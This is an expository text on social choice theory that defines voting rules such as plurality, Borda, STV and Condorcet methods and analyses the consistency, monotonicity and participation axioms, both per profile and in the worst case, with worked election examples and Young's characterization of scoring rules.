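# Consistency, Monotonicity and Participation in Voting: Worst-Case and Smoothed Satisfaction

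## Voting rules and what it means to satisfy an axiom

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. It took shape in eighteenth-century France, where Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about who should win an election when voters rank more than two candidates. In much of the work since then, theorists state axioms, which are properties that a reasonable voting rule ought to have, and work out which rules satisfy them. Roughly, consistency requires that a candidate who wins in every part of the electorate also wins in the whole, monotonicity requires that extra support never makes a winner lose, and participation requires that no voter gets a better result by staying home.

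### Ballots, histograms and margins

An election has n voters and m candidates. Each voter submits a ranking, which lists all the candidates from best to worst without ties. There are m! = m × (m−1) × … × 1 possible rankings, which is 6 for three candidates and 120 for five. A profile is the list of submitted rankings, one per voter.

Most rules in use ignore who cast which ballot, so they depend only on how many voters hold each ranking. Dividing those counts by n gives the histogram, the share of voters behind each possible ranking. A histogram is a list of m! numbers that add up to 1, so each profile corresponds to a point in space, and two profiles can be near each other or far apart. Replacing each ballot with ten copies leaves the histogram unchanged, and all the rules defined below still elect the same winners.

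The other basic quantity is the margin of x over y. To find it, count the voters who prefer x to y and subtract those who prefer y to x. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) gives an example with five voters. Two rank the candidates abc (a first, c last), one ranks them bca, and two rank them cab. Four of the five rank a above b, so the margin of a over b is 4 − 1 = 3. The margins of b over c and of c over a are both 1.

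A Condorcet winner is a candidate with a positive margin over every rival. The five-voter profile has none, because a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can form a cycle like this even though no individual voter's preferences do. The margins in a profile are all odd when the number of voters n is odd and all even when n is even, so a head-to-head tie requires an even number of voters.

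### The rules

A positional scoring rule fixes a list of points s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₘ, with s₁ > sₘ. A candidate gets s₁ points for each ballot that ranks them first, s₂ for each that ranks them second, and so on, and the candidate with the most points wins. Plurality uses (1, 0, …, 0), so only first places count. Veto uses (1, …, 1, 0), so it elects the candidate with the fewest last places. Borda uses (m−1, m−2, …, 0). The Borda winner is also the candidate with the largest sum of margins over the others, so Borda, unlike plurality, depends only on the margins.

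The single transferable vote (STV) with one winner is also called instant-runoff or ranked-choice voting. Each round removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of those ballots to its highest-ranked remaining candidate. The last remaining candidate wins. Australia uses STV in parliamentary elections, and Maine uses it in statewide elections (Procaccia and Singh, *Voting Rules*, 2026).

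A Condorcet rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Condorcet rules differ in how they handle profiles without one, as the five-voter cycle shows.

- Copeland gives a candidate one point for each head-to-head win and, in the usual version, half a point for each head-to-head tie. In the cycle everyone has one win, so all three candidates tie.
- Maximin (also minimax) elects the candidate whose worst margin is highest. The worst margins are −1 for a, −3 for b and −1 for c, so a and c tie.
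- Kemeny (or Kemeny–Young) searches for the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots, counting one disagreement for every voter and every pair of candidates which that voter orders the other way. The top of that ranking wins. Here abc and cab have 6 disagreements each and every other ranking has more, which again leaves a and c.
- Ranked pairs goes through the head-to-head wins from the largest margin down and locks each one in, unless it would close a cycle with wins already locked. The winner is the candidate with no locked loss. The win of a over b goes in first. The other two wins have equal margins: locking b over c next makes a the winner, and locking c over a next makes c the winner.
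- Schulze (or beat path) compares chains of wins. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin, and x wins if, for every rival y, the strongest chain from x to y is at least as strong as the strongest chain from y back to x. The win of a over b has strength 3 and the chain back, from b through c to a, has strength 1, so b is out. All the remaining comparisons are level at 1, and a and c tie.
- Black elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the Borda winner. The Borda scores are 6 for a, 5 for c and 4 for b, so a wins alone.

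Maximin, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze all select a and c because, as Brandt and colleagues note, these four rules always agree when there are three candidates. They can differ only when there are four or more.

### Ties

A voting rule is irresolute if it may return several winners and resolute if it always returns exactly one. Adding a tie-breaker, such as alphabetical order or the chair's own ranking, makes an irresolute rule resolute. Every resolute rule needs some way to break ties, because if one voter ranks a above b and the other ranks b above a, choosing a single winner must favour either one of the voters or one of the candidates.

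Under STV, the treatment of ties can change the winner, because ties can arise in the middle of the count. Procaccia and Singh run STV on five ballots: abcd, abcd, bcda, cbda and dbca. Candidates b, c and d tie for last place with one first-place vote each. Procaccia and Singh break the tie alphabetically and remove b, after which c wins. If c or d is removed instead, b wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines STV so that all the tied candidates drop out at once, which makes a the winner even though three of the five voters rank a last. Lirong Xia's *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (2021) uses a convention called "parallel universes", in which a candidate is a winner if some way of breaking the ties makes them win. On these ballots, the winners are b and c.

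In the space of histograms, ties mostly lie on thin boundaries. Plurality, for instance, has a tie between a and b only where exactly equal shares of voters rank them first. In *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) use this geometry to define a general class of "hyperplane rules". For each such rule, finitely many flat surfaces divide the space into regions, and the set of winners is constant inside each region. The class contains essentially every standard rule, including all the ones above. Copeland is unusual because its ties can fill whole regions. For example, the three-way tie in the five-voter cycle survives any shift of the shares too small to reverse a majority.

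### One profile, four winners

The main voting rules can choose different winners even when there is a Condorcet winner, as they do on a profile of 100 voters and five candidates given by Procaccia and Singh.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 33 | a b c d e |
| 16 | b d c e a |
| 3 | c d b a e |
| 8 | c e b d a |
| 18 | d e c b a |
| 22 | e c b d a |

The scores come out as follows.

| Candidate | First places | Borda points | Worst margin | Fate under STV |
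|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | **33** | 135 | −34 | loses the last round, 33–67 |
| b | 16 | **247** | −2 | out in round two |
| c | 11 | 244 | **+2** | out in round one |
| d | 18 | 192 | −58 | **elected** |
| e | 22 | 182 | −40 | out in round three |

Plurality elects a, although 64 of the 100 voters put a last. Borda elects b. Candidate c beats b by 51 to 49, e by 60 to 40, d by 66 to 34 and a by 67 to 33, so c is the Condorcet winner. Maximin, Copeland, Kemeny, ranked pairs, Schulze and Black therefore all elect c.

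STV first eliminates c, who has only 11 first places. Three of those ballots go to d and eight to e, which leaves a with 33, e with 30, d with 21 and b with 16. STV then eliminates b, and all 16 ballots go to d, who now leads with 37. It eliminates e next, and all 30 of e's ballots rank d above a, so d wins 67 to 33.

Some of these results are close. If two of the 22 voters in the last row swapped b and c, b would become the Condorcet winner and maximin would elect b, as Borda does. The plurality winner would stay the same however any five voters changed their rankings.

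### Axioms and the worst case

An axiom here is a yes-or-no test of a voting rule at one profile. Xia calls this a per-profile axiom, also known as a single-profile axiom, and writes it as a function X(r, P) that equals 1 if rule r passes at profile P and 0 if it fails. For example, a rule passes the Condorcet criterion at P if it elects the Condorcet winner or if P has none. At the 100-voter profile, maximin passes, while plurality, Borda and STV fail.

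In the worst-case sense, a rule r satisfies an axiom X if X(r, P) = 1 for every profile P, with any number of voters. Otherwise it violates the axiom, and any profile where it fails is a counterexample.

The 100-voter profile is enough to show that plurality, Borda and STV violate the Condorcet criterion. Proving that maximin satisfies it requires an argument that covers all profiles, however many examples agree with it. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate, so its worst margin is positive. Every other candidate loses to the Condorcet winner and so has a negative worst margin. Maximin picks the candidate with the highest worst margin, which is therefore the Condorcet winner.

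The worst-case standard assumes nothing about how people vote. A rule that meets it satisfies the axiom at every profile, and Xia grants that this may be what one wants when the stakes are high, as in political elections. But every rule fails the standard for some axiom. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the best-known example: with three or more candidates, any single-winner rule under which every candidate can win is either a dictatorship or lets some voter, at some profile, benefit from misreporting their ranking. A list of worst-case verdicts therefore shows a few violations for every rule, without recording how much each one matters. Flanigan and colleagues point out that a rule that fails at many profiles gets the same entry as one that fails only at contrived profiles.

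Veto and STV both violate the Condorcet criterion. On 315 election profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, Xia found that veto violated it 25.8% of the time and STV 0.3% of the time, which is a single profile. Worst-case analysis leaves out this difference, which matters to anyone choosing between the two rules on Condorcet grounds.

The alternative is to measure how likely a failure is. In the smoothed model, an adversary chooses the voters' underlying preferences, and random noise then perturbs each ballot. Smoothed satisfaction is the lowest probability of satisfying the axiom that the adversary can force.

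### Reading growth rates

Probabilities of this kind depend on the number of voters, n, and theorems about them usually give the rate at which they shrink or grow rather than their exact values. Four symbols describe these rates. Let f and g be positive quantities that depend on n.

- f = O(g) means that, once n is large enough, f is at most some constant times g.
- f = Ω(g) means that, once n is large enough, f is at least some positive constant times g.
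- f = Θ(g) means both, so f and g grow or shrink at the same speed.
- f = o(g) means that f becomes negligible next to g: the ratio f/g tends to 0.

If an even number n of voters choose between two candidates by tossing fair coins, the probability of an exact tie is close to 0.8/√n, which is Θ(1/√n). That is about 8% with 100 voters, 0.8% with 10,000 and 0.08% with a million, so the probability falls by a factor of 10 each time the number of voters grows by a factor of 100.

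If the coins are instead biased so that each voter picks the first candidate with probability 60%, the probability of a tie is about 1% with 100 voters and about three in a hundred billion with 1,000. This much faster decay is written exp(−Θ(n)). Θ(1) describes a quantity that does not shrink toward zero as n grows, such as the probability that the first candidate is ahead when the coins are fair, which approaches one half.

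Asymptotic notation hides constants, which can be large. A failure probability of 1000/√n is Θ(1/√n), but the formula does not drop below 1 until there are more than a million voters. The constant usually depends on the number of candidates and the amount of noise in the ballots.

The same notation describes the size of a group of voters. A bloc of size n^0.4 is o(√n). It has about 40 members in an electorate of 10,000, where √n is 100, and about 250 in an electorate of a million, where √n is 1,000. A bloc of 1% of the voters is Θ(n), which is much larger than √n when n is large.

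## The three axioms, for all profiles and for one profile

To check the Condorcet criterion at a profile, we only need to compare that profile's Condorcet winner with the elected candidate. Consistency, monotonicity and participation instead compare the winner at one profile with the winner at another, after some voters have stayed home, changed their ballots or merged with a different group. To write such an axiom as a yes-or-no test X(r, P), we have to decide which profile in the comparison gets the 0 when the axiom is violated, and how many voters may act at once. These decisions mostly make no difference to worst-case satisfaction, but they can change whether a rule satisfies the axiom at a single profile, so they also matter for smoothed satisfaction.

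### A seventeen-voter election

One small STV election illustrates all three axioms. Seventeen voters rank candidates A, B and C, and two of them later change their ballots.

| Ranking | Voters at P | Voters at P′ |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 6 | 8 |
| CAB | 5 | 5 |
| BCA | 4 | 4 |
| BAC | 2 | 0 |

At profile P, A and B each have six first places and C has five. STV removes C, the five CAB ballots go to A, and A beats B by 11 to 6.

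At P′, the two BAC voters move A up one place and vote ABC. A now has eight first places, C has five and B has four, so STV removes B instead of C. The four BCA ballots go to C, who beats A 9 to 8.

The two voters already ranked A above C, so their change did not help A against C. It only changed A's opponent in the last round from B, whom A beats easily, to C, who beats A by one vote.

### Monotonicity: one ballot or many

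A rule is monotone in the classical sense if raising the current winner on some ballots, without changing the relative order of the other candidates, never makes that candidate lose. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, a 2023 study of real ranked ballots, states the condition on the other candidates explicitly.

For a resolute rule r, write r(P) for the winner at P. Xia gives two single-profile versions.

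- Mono¹(r, P) = 1 if r(P) still wins at every profile that results from raising r(P) in one vote of P.
- Mono²(r, P) = 1 if r(P) still wins at every profile that results from raising r(P) in arbitrarily many votes of P.

A rule passes Mono¹ at every profile exactly when it passes Mono² at every profile. Mono² implies Mono¹ because raising A on one ballot is a special case of raising A on several. For the converse, suppose r passes Mono¹ at every profile and A wins at P. Let P₀ = P, P₁, …, Pₖ be the successive profiles when A is raised on any k ballots, one ballot at a time. If A wins at Pᵢ, then Mono¹ at Pᵢ implies that A also wins at Pᵢ₊₁, because the two profiles differ by one raised vote. By induction A wins at Pₖ, so r passes Mono² at P.

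The proof uses Mono¹ at P and at every later profile P₁, P₂, and so on. If Mono¹ holds only at P, the proof stops after one step, and its conclusion can be false. The seventeen-voter profile is too small to show this cleanly, because raising A on one BAC ballot already leaves B and C tied for last place. Ten copies of that profile are enough. They contain 60 ABC, 50 CAB, 40 BCA and 20 BAC ballots, which give A and B 60 first places each and C 50.

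Raising A on any one of these 170 ballots takes at most one first place from B, so C is still last and drops out, and A beats B by at least 110 to 60. STV therefore passes Mono¹ here. Raising A on all twenty BAC ballots instead gives ten copies of P′, where C beats A by 90 to 80, so STV fails Mono² at the same profile.

Mono¹ must fail at some profile between the two. After ten ballots are raised, B and C are tied with 50 first places each. If the tie-breaker removes B, A loses, so the profile with nine raised ballots fails Mono¹. If it removes C, A still wins with ten raised ballots but loses with eleven, so the profile with ten fails.

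Flanigan and colleagues use a version of monotonicity between Mono¹ and Mono². It requires that no group of at most ρ(n) voters can bring about the failure, where the cap ρ(n) may grow with the number of voters n. A cap of 1 corresponds to Mono¹ and a cap of n to Mono². At the 170-voter profile, STV passes for caps up to 9 and fails for caps of 11 or more. At a cap of 10, the result depends on the tie-breaker.

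With t copies of P instead of ten, t + 1 of the 17t ballots must be raised, which is slightly more than 1/17 of them, or about 6%. The histogram is the same for every t, so whether Mono¹ passes depends on the number of voters as well as the histogram. A cap of √n eventually falls below 6% of the voters, and STV then passes at these profiles, but a cap of one voter in ten never falls that low. The smoothed results for small and large groups depend on the same distinction.

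In Flanigan and colleagues' formal definition of the group version, the group changes its votes "without decreasing the position" of the winner. Read literally, this means the members may also reorder the other candidates, which makes the axiom far more demanding than the classical one. Take plurality with 4 ABC, 3 BAC and 2 CAB. A wins with four first places. If the two CAB voters switch to BAC, A remains second on their ballots, but B now wins with five, so plurality fails the literal version. Plurality never fails the classical version, since raising a winner cannot take a first place away from it or give one to a rival. The ambiguity does not affect Flanigan and colleagues' theorem about small groups, which covers every way the members might change their ballots.

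Woodall (1997), in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, distinguishes nine forms of monotonicity for ranked ballots. From here on, "monotonicity" means the classical requirement, and Mono¹, Mono² or a group cap is specified where the version matters.

### Which profile counts as the counterexample

A monotonicity failure involves two profiles, one where a candidate wins and one where the same candidate has more support but loses. Xia's tests start from the winner, so they assign the 0 to the profile with less support. An equally natural test starts from the loser and requires that no losing candidate could have won by being ranked lower on some ballots.

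In the seventeen-voter election the two tests disagree about both profiles.

| Test | At P (A wins) | At P′ (C wins) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the winner on any number of ballots | fails: raising A gives P′ | passes |
| Lower a loser on any number of ballots | passes | fails: lowering A gives P |

The two failures are the same pair of ballots seen from opposite ends. The two passes take a short check.

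C wins at P′. Raising C leaves C with at least five first places and B with at most four, so C cannot be eliminated first. If B is eliminated first, C beats A by at least 9 to 8. For A to be eliminated first or tie for last, at least four ABC voters must have moved C to the top, which gives C at least nine of the seventeen first places.

At P the losers are B and C. Lowering C leaves C with at most five first places and A and B with at least six each, so C is still eliminated first. Lowering B leaves B with at most six first places and A with at least six. A could then be eliminated first only if all three candidates had at least six, which is impossible with seventeen ballots. So A reaches the final round, and if B does too, B loses by at least 11 to 6.

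Monotonicity can be defined by raising a winner or by lowering a loser, and the choice does not affect worst-case satisfaction. If raising a winner A turns profile P into a profile P′ where A loses, then lowering A turns P′ back into P, so a rule has a counterexample of one kind if and only if it has one of the other. The two definitions place the failure at different profiles, P for raising a winner and P′ for lowering a loser. Flanigan and colleagues describe group-monotonicity in their main text by lowering a non-winner but define it formally in their appendix by raising a winner.

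Studies of actual elections have to keep the two directions apart, because an actual election supplies only one profile. Miller's *Closeness Matters* (2012), a paper on instant-runoff elections with three candidates, uses monotonicity failure to cover both, since more first preferences can make a candidate lose and fewer can make a candidate win. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) calls these the upward and the downward paradox and notes that an election can show either one without the other, as P and P′ do. The number of failures found in a collection of real ballots therefore depends on whether the researchers looked for one or both.

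The complaint also differs between the two cases. At P the elected candidate would have lost with more support, but nobody who voted has been harmed. At P′ a losing candidate can complain that they would have won if two particular supporters had not voted.

### Consistency: two parts or many

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, state the classical definition of consistency, for rules that may return several winners, as follows. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the profiles of two electorates with no voter in common, let Q₁ + Q₂ be their combined profile, and let f give the set of winners.

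If f(Q₁) ∩ f(Q₂) ≠ ∅, then f(Q₁ + Q₂) = f(Q₁) ∩ f(Q₂).

So if the two winner sets overlap, the union elects exactly the candidates in both. Suppose one district under plurality has 2 ABC and 2 BAC voters, and another has 2 ACB and 2 CAB voters. The first elects A and B, and the second elects A and C. In the union, A has four first places and B and C have two each, so A wins alone, as the definition requires. If the two winner sets are disjoint, the definition doesn't restrict who wins in the union.

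Young and Levenglick apply the same formula to rules that output whole rankings, with f now giving a set of consensus rankings. This is a separate requirement from consistency of winners. Suppose two committees both put A first but disagree on the order of B and C. Consistency of winners requires the joint committee to choose A, but consistency of rankings requires nothing, since the committees share no ranking. Young and Levenglick also show that a rule's winners can be consistent even when the rankings it takes them from are not. The rest of this section uses the axiom about winners.

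To get a single-profile test, Xia starts from the combined electorate and looks at the ways of dividing it:

Consistency(r, P) = 1 if r(P) = r(Q₁) for every split of P into two parts Q₁ and Q₂ with r(Q₁) = r(Q₂).

At P′ STV fails this test.

| | ABC | CAB | BCA | First out | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | C | A beats B, 7–4 |
| Part 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | B | A beats C, 4–2 |
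| All of P′ | 8 | 5 | 4 | B | C beats A, 9–8 |

A wins in both parts but loses in the whole, which is a reinforcement paradox. A beats B in the final round of one part and C in the final round of the other. The four BCA voters, whose transfers would elect C, are all in the part where C is eliminated before B.

Consistency holds at P, although monotonicity fails there. A consistency violation would require splitting P into parts that all elect B outright or all elect C outright. First, C cannot win every part. To win a part, C must beat either A or B in the last round. If C beats A, then B was eliminated earlier with no more first places than C. If C beats B, then C has a majority of first places in that part, because every ballot at P that ranks C above B has C at the top. Either way, C has at least as many first places as B in each part, and therefore in total. But at P, C has five first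 places and B has six.

The case of B is similar. If B wins a part against C, then A went out first with no more first places than B or C. If B wins a part against A, then B has more first places than A and C combined. Either way, B has at least as many first places as A in every part. Their totals at P are equal, so B cannot have strictly more than A in any part. Hence A goes out first in every part and has no more first places than C overall. But A has six first places and C has five, a contradiction.

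Flanigan and colleagues say that a voting rule satisfies consistency at a profile if, for every partition of the profile into any number of sub-profiles that all have the same set of winners, the whole profile also has that set of winners.

The two-part and many-part versions are equivalent when required at all profiles, by an induction much like the one for monotonicity. Suppose the two-part version holds everywhere, and P = Q₁ + … + Qₜ where each part elects W. Then Q₁ elects W, and if Q₁ + … + Qₖ elects W, so does Q₁ + … + Qₖ₊₁, by the two-part version applied to Q₁ + … + Qₖ and Qₖ₊₁. After t − 1 steps, P elects W. Conversely, the two-part version is the case t = 2 of the many-part one.

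This proof also passes through intermediate profiles, and the two-part and many-part tests can again give different results at a single profile. Suppose a rule elects the voter's favourite when there is one voter, and a fixed candidate B when there are two or more. Take three voters who all rank A first. If we split them into three single voters, A wins every part but B wins the whole profile, so the many-part test fails. Any split into two parts consists of one voter, who elects A, and a pair, who elect B. The winners differ, so the condition never applies and the two-part test passes. The rule fails the two-part test at the profile with two of these voters, which is the intermediate step in the induction.

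For STV with three candidates, at least when there are no ties, any profile that violates consistency when split into many parts also violates it when split into two. Suppose A wins every part. If we merge the parts where C is eliminated first, C still has the fewest first places and A still beats B, so A wins the merged part. The same holds for the parts where B is eliminated first. So if A loses the full profile, splitting it into these two merged parts also violates consistency. With more candidates there are more possible elimination orders, so this argument can leave more than two parts.

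Both single-profile versions also apply only when the parts have identical winner sets, while Young and Levenglick's classical version applies whenever the sets overlap. This makes no difference for a resolute rule, since two sets with one member each overlap only if they are equal, but it does for irresolute rules. For example, the rule that elects every candidate with at least one first place passes the identical-set test at every profile, because if all the parts elect W, the whole elects W. But when one district elects A and B and another elects A and C, the union elects all three candidates instead of A alone, which violates the classical definition.

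### Participation: single voters and groups

Xia states participation for resolute rules:

PAR(r, P) = 1 if, for every voter j, r(P) is at least as good as r(P − Rⱼ) according to Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is voter j's ranking and P − Rⱼ is the profile without that ballot. Rⱼ is both the ballot and the standard for judging the result, so the axiom concerns sincere voters.

At P′, where C wins, STV passes PAR. The five CAB voters already have their first choice. If one of the four BCA voters leaves, B still goes out first and A and C tie at 8 to 8. That voter prefers C to A, so neither result of the tie would be better for them. If one of the eight ABC voters leaves, B goes out first and C still wins, beating A 9 to 7.

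But if five of the ABC voters stay home, the remaining ballots are 3 ABC, 5 CAB and 4 BCA. A now has the fewest first places and drops out, the three ABC ballots go to B, and B beats C by 7 to 5. All five absentees prefer B to C. When they vote, A survives the first round, B is eliminated instead, and C beats A.

In the group version from Flanigan and colleagues, a rule satisfies ρ(n)-group-participation at a profile if no group of at most ρ(n) voters can leave and make all its members at least as well off and one of them strictly better off. At P′, STV satisfies this when ρ(n) = 3 and fails it when ρ(n) = 5. When ρ(n) = 4, the result depends on how ties are broken, because the departure of four voters leaves A and B tied with four first places each.

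A similar induction extends PAR from one voter to a group, but it covers only groups whose members share a ranking. Suppose a resolute rule satisfies PAR at every profile, and k voters with ranking R leave one at a time. No departure improves the outcome according to R, so by transitivity the final outcome is no better than the first. The rule is therefore also immune to joint abstention by voters with identical rankings. STV at P′ illustrates the contrapositive. As ABC voters leave one by one, C wins as long as A has at least five first places. When A drops to four, A and B tie. If the tie-breaker removes A, B wins and PAR fails at the profile with five ABC voters; if it removes B, C wins again and PAR fails at the profile with four.

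The argument does not extend to groups whose members have different rankings. If voter 1 leaves and then voter 2, PAR implies that voter 1 does not gain from the first departure and voter 2 does not gain from the second. These comparisons use different rankings, so transitivity cannot combine them. Whether a mixed group can gain must be checked separately for each rule.

As with monotonicity, the failure could have been assigned to a different profile. The comparison at P′ is between 17 voters and 12. PAR and its group version put the 0 at the larger profile, where the dissatisfied voters are present. A test on joining would put it at the smaller one, where B wins until five ABC voters join and C wins instead. Such a test has to consider every ballot a newcomer might cast, while PAR needs only the ballots already cast, so PAR is easier to apply to election data. Even so, the literature has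 no single standard, and *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* notes that writers have defined the no-show paradox in different ways even for single-winner elections.

### When several candidates win

Xia's formulas for monotonicity and participation compare one winner with another, which works for a resolute rule. If the outcomes are sets, each axiom needs a convention for handling them.

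When a rule can return tied winners, the obvious way to define monotonicity is to require that a winner A still be among the winners after voters raise A. Flanigan and colleagues use this definition. Requiring the winner set to stay the same would be wrong, because if A and B tie and a voter then raises A, A should be allowed to win alone.

Monotonicity can be easier to satisfy when A only has to remain among the winners. Raising A on just one of the two BAC ballots in P makes B and C tie for last with five first places each. If STV removes C, A wins; if it removes B, C beats A by 9 to 8. The winners under the parallel-universes convention are A and C, so STV passes the test for this change. A resolute version of STV that removes B in such a tie fails it.

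For participation, voters have to compare sets of winners. Flanigan and colleagues assume that each voter judges a set by their favourite member of it. A voter with ranking ABC is then indifferent between {A, B} and {A}, since A is the best member of both. If a coin toss decides ties, though, the change from {A, B} to {A} raises A's chance of winning from one half to certainty. A change from {B} to {A, C} counts as a gain for this voter, although C, whom the voter ranks last, might then be elected. If voters judged a set by its worst member instead, the first change would be a gain and the second a loss. Resolute rules avoid the issue, but then the tie-breaker becomes part of the rule and can itself produce failures.

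These differences all concern profiles with a tie before or after the change. They can alter a worst-case verdict, because one tied profile is enough for a violation.

### Non-dictatorship

Xia lists thirteen familiar axioms that fit the format X(r, P), including consistency, monotonicity and participation, and one that had no obvious single-profile version, non-dictatorship. A rule satisfies non-dictatorship if, for each voter, there is some profile at which that voter's top choice does not win.

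Non-dictatorship is hard to define for a single profile because of its logical form. Consistency, monotonicity and participation each require something to hold at every profile, so a rule that violates one of them does so at a particular profile. Non-dictatorship requires only that certain profiles exist, so no particular profile is responsible when it fails. Voter 1's favourite winning at P is no evidence of a dictatorship, for example, because that happens at some profiles under every reasonable rule. One could define X(r, P) to be 1 at all profiles if r is not a dictatorship and 0 at all profiles if it is. This would technically have the right form, but its value would not depend on P, so the probability of satisfying it would always be 0 or 1.

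Flanigan and colleagues propose a substitute for non-dictatorship that depends on the profile. Local non-dictatorship holds at P if each voter i could change only their own ballot so that their new first choice does not win. This is stronger than the original axiom. For example, a rule that elects voter 1's favourite at every profile except one, chosen arbitrarily, satisfies non-dictatorship. But it violates local non-dictatorship at every profile that voter 1 cannot turn into the exceptional one by changing their own ballot, which is nearly all of them.

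## Worst-case results on consistency and monotonicity

Positional scoring rules satisfy consistency at every profile, and among rules that treat all voters equally and all candidates equally, they are almost the only ones that do. Many more rules satisfy monotonicity, including scoring rules, Copeland, maximin, Kemeny, ranked pairs, Schulze and Black. STV fails both axioms, as the seventeen-voter election showed.

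### Points add up

Scoring rules are consistent because a candidate's points in a combined electorate are the sum of their points in the two parts. Suppose x wins both parts. Then no rival has more points than x in either part, so no rival has more in the whole. A rival can equal x's total only by equalling x in each part, which means winning both parts. The winners of the whole are therefore exactly the candidates who win both parts, as the classical definition requires.

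The proof uses only the fact that points add, so it also covers rules that don't give more points for a higher place. For example, the rule that gives (0, 0, 1) points for first, second and third place is consistent, even though it elects the candidate with the most last places.

### Young's theorem

H. Peyton Young proved that a voting rule satisfies consistency and the mild conditions of anonymity, neutrality and continuity if and only if it is a scoring rule. Here a scoring rule may assign points to positions in any order, or assign the same points to every position, in which case all candidates always tie. In 1974 Young published a version for rules that output rankings, and in 1975 one for rules that output winners. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, notes that Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*,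 had already reached a similar result.

Each of the four conditions excludes something.

- Anonymity means that the rule treats all voters alike. Without it, a rule could count voter 1's points twice and still be consistent.
- Neutrality means that the rule treats all candidates alike. Without it, the rule that always elects a would qualify.
- Continuity means that a large enough group outweighs any fixed small one. Formally, for any profiles P and P′, the winners of k copies of P plus one copy of P′ are all winners of P once k is large enough. The small group can break ties and do nothing more.
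- Consistency excludes the rest. Maximin, for example, satisfies the other three conditions.

Continuity excludes plurality with ties broken by second places. On the ballots abc and bca, a and b tie with one first place each, and b wins because b has a second place and a has none. If one acb voter is added to k copies of these two ballots, a wins by k + 1 first places to k, however large k is. Without continuity, Young's theorem also admits composite scoring rules like this one, in which a second scoring rule breaks the ties of the first, a third breaks any that remain, and so on.

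The proof, which Merlin sets out for rules that output rankings, is geometric. It takes two candidates a and b and, for each ballot position, subtracts the number of times b holds it from the number of times a does. Anonymity, neutrality and consistency together imply that these differences determine how the rule ranks a against b. If the rule ranks a above b in two profiles, consistency requires it to do so in their union too. The set of profiles with a above b is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its members. The set with b above a is convex for the same reason. A flat surface can separate two convex sets that do not overlap, and the coefficients in the equation of that surface are the points s₁, …, sₘ. Neutrality makes the same points work for every pair of candidates, and continuity makes every profile on the surface a tie.

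A consistent rule therefore gives each candidate a convex winning region in the space of histograms. When two groups merge, the combined histogram is a weighted average of the two groups' histograms, so it lies on the line segment between them. A reinforcement paradox occurs when both endpoints lie in a candidate's winning region but a point between them does not.

### Why no Condorcet rule is consistent

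Two voters rank the candidates abc, two rank them bca and two rank them cab. Candidate a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 4 to 2. A rule has to elect someone, so suppose a is among the winners.

Three more voters now join, two with acb and one with cab. Among these three, a beats c by 2 to 1 and b by 3 to 0, so every Condorcet rule elects a. Consistency then requires a to win among all nine voters. But in that combined electorate, c beats both a and b by 5 to 4, so a Condorcet rule must elect c alone. If the rule elects b or c from the original six voters instead, the same argument works after rotating the candidates' names in the three added ballots.

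Brandt and colleagues credit this nine-voter proof to Keyvan Kardel. The original argument by Young and Levenglick is more general but uses more voters. It starts from any profile of n voters and at least three candidates with no Condorcet winner. Suppose a wins in this profile, and b beats a by a margin of d. The argument adds n + d voters who rank a first and b second, and n voters who rank b first and a second, all ranking the other candidates in the same order. Among the new voters, a is the Condorcet winner. When they are combined with two copies of the starting profile, b beats a by 2d − d = d and also beats everyone else, so b is the Condorcet winner of the combined profile. For the smallest cycle, with n = 3 and d = 1, this takes 6 + 7 = 13 voters.

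Both proofs use a majority cycle, which affects scoring rules and Condorcet rules differently. In the six-voter group, every candidate holds every position twice, so any scoring rule gives all three the same points, and adding the group to an electorate never changes who wins. Adding it does change the margin between each pair of candidates by 2, which is enough to reverse a one-vote victory. A rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must declare a three-way tie in the group. Consistency then requires that adding the group to a larger electorate leave the winners unchanged, which a Condorcet rule cannot always guarantee.

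A five-voter profile shows the same for scoring rules alone. Two voters submit the ballot abc, and one each submits bac, bca and cab, so a beats both b and c by 3 to 2. But a and b each have two first places, two second places and one last place, so every scoring rule gives them equal points. Therefore no scoring rule, simple or composite, can elect a alone.

### Kemeny: consistent rankings, inconsistent winners

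Kemeny satisfies consistency when its output is a ranking, for the same reason that scoring rules satisfy it for winners. It chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the ballots, and these counts add across electorates, so a ranking that is best in both parts is best in the whole. Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny is the only neutral rule for rankings that combines this form of consistency with a Condorcet condition. Their condition implies that no candidate may be ranked immediately below someone they beat head to head. A Condorcet winner must therefore come first, since they beat any candidate who could be ranked directly above them.

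The consistency disappears when we keep only the top of the ranking. The nine voters above show how.

| Ranking | Disagreements, six voters | Disagreements, three voters | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | **8** | 4 | 12 |
| acb | 10 | **1** | 11 |
| bac | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| bca | **8** | 8 | 16 |
| cab | **8** | 2 | **10** |
| cba | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Candidate a is a winner among the six voters, through the ranking abc, and the only winner among the three, through acb. No ranking is best in both groups, so consistency of rankings does not constrain the outcome for the combined electorate. The ranking cab, a close second among the three voters, has the lowest total over both groups, so c wins. A candidate can win each group through a different ranking, and neither ranking has to do well in the other group.

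### From eight voters on

In 2022, Hervé Moulin asked for the smallest number of voters at which consistency and the Condorcet criterion conflict. For three candidates, Brandt and colleagues found that it is eight. Every Condorcet rule has a reinforcement paradox on some profile with at most eight voters, and at least one has none with seven or fewer.

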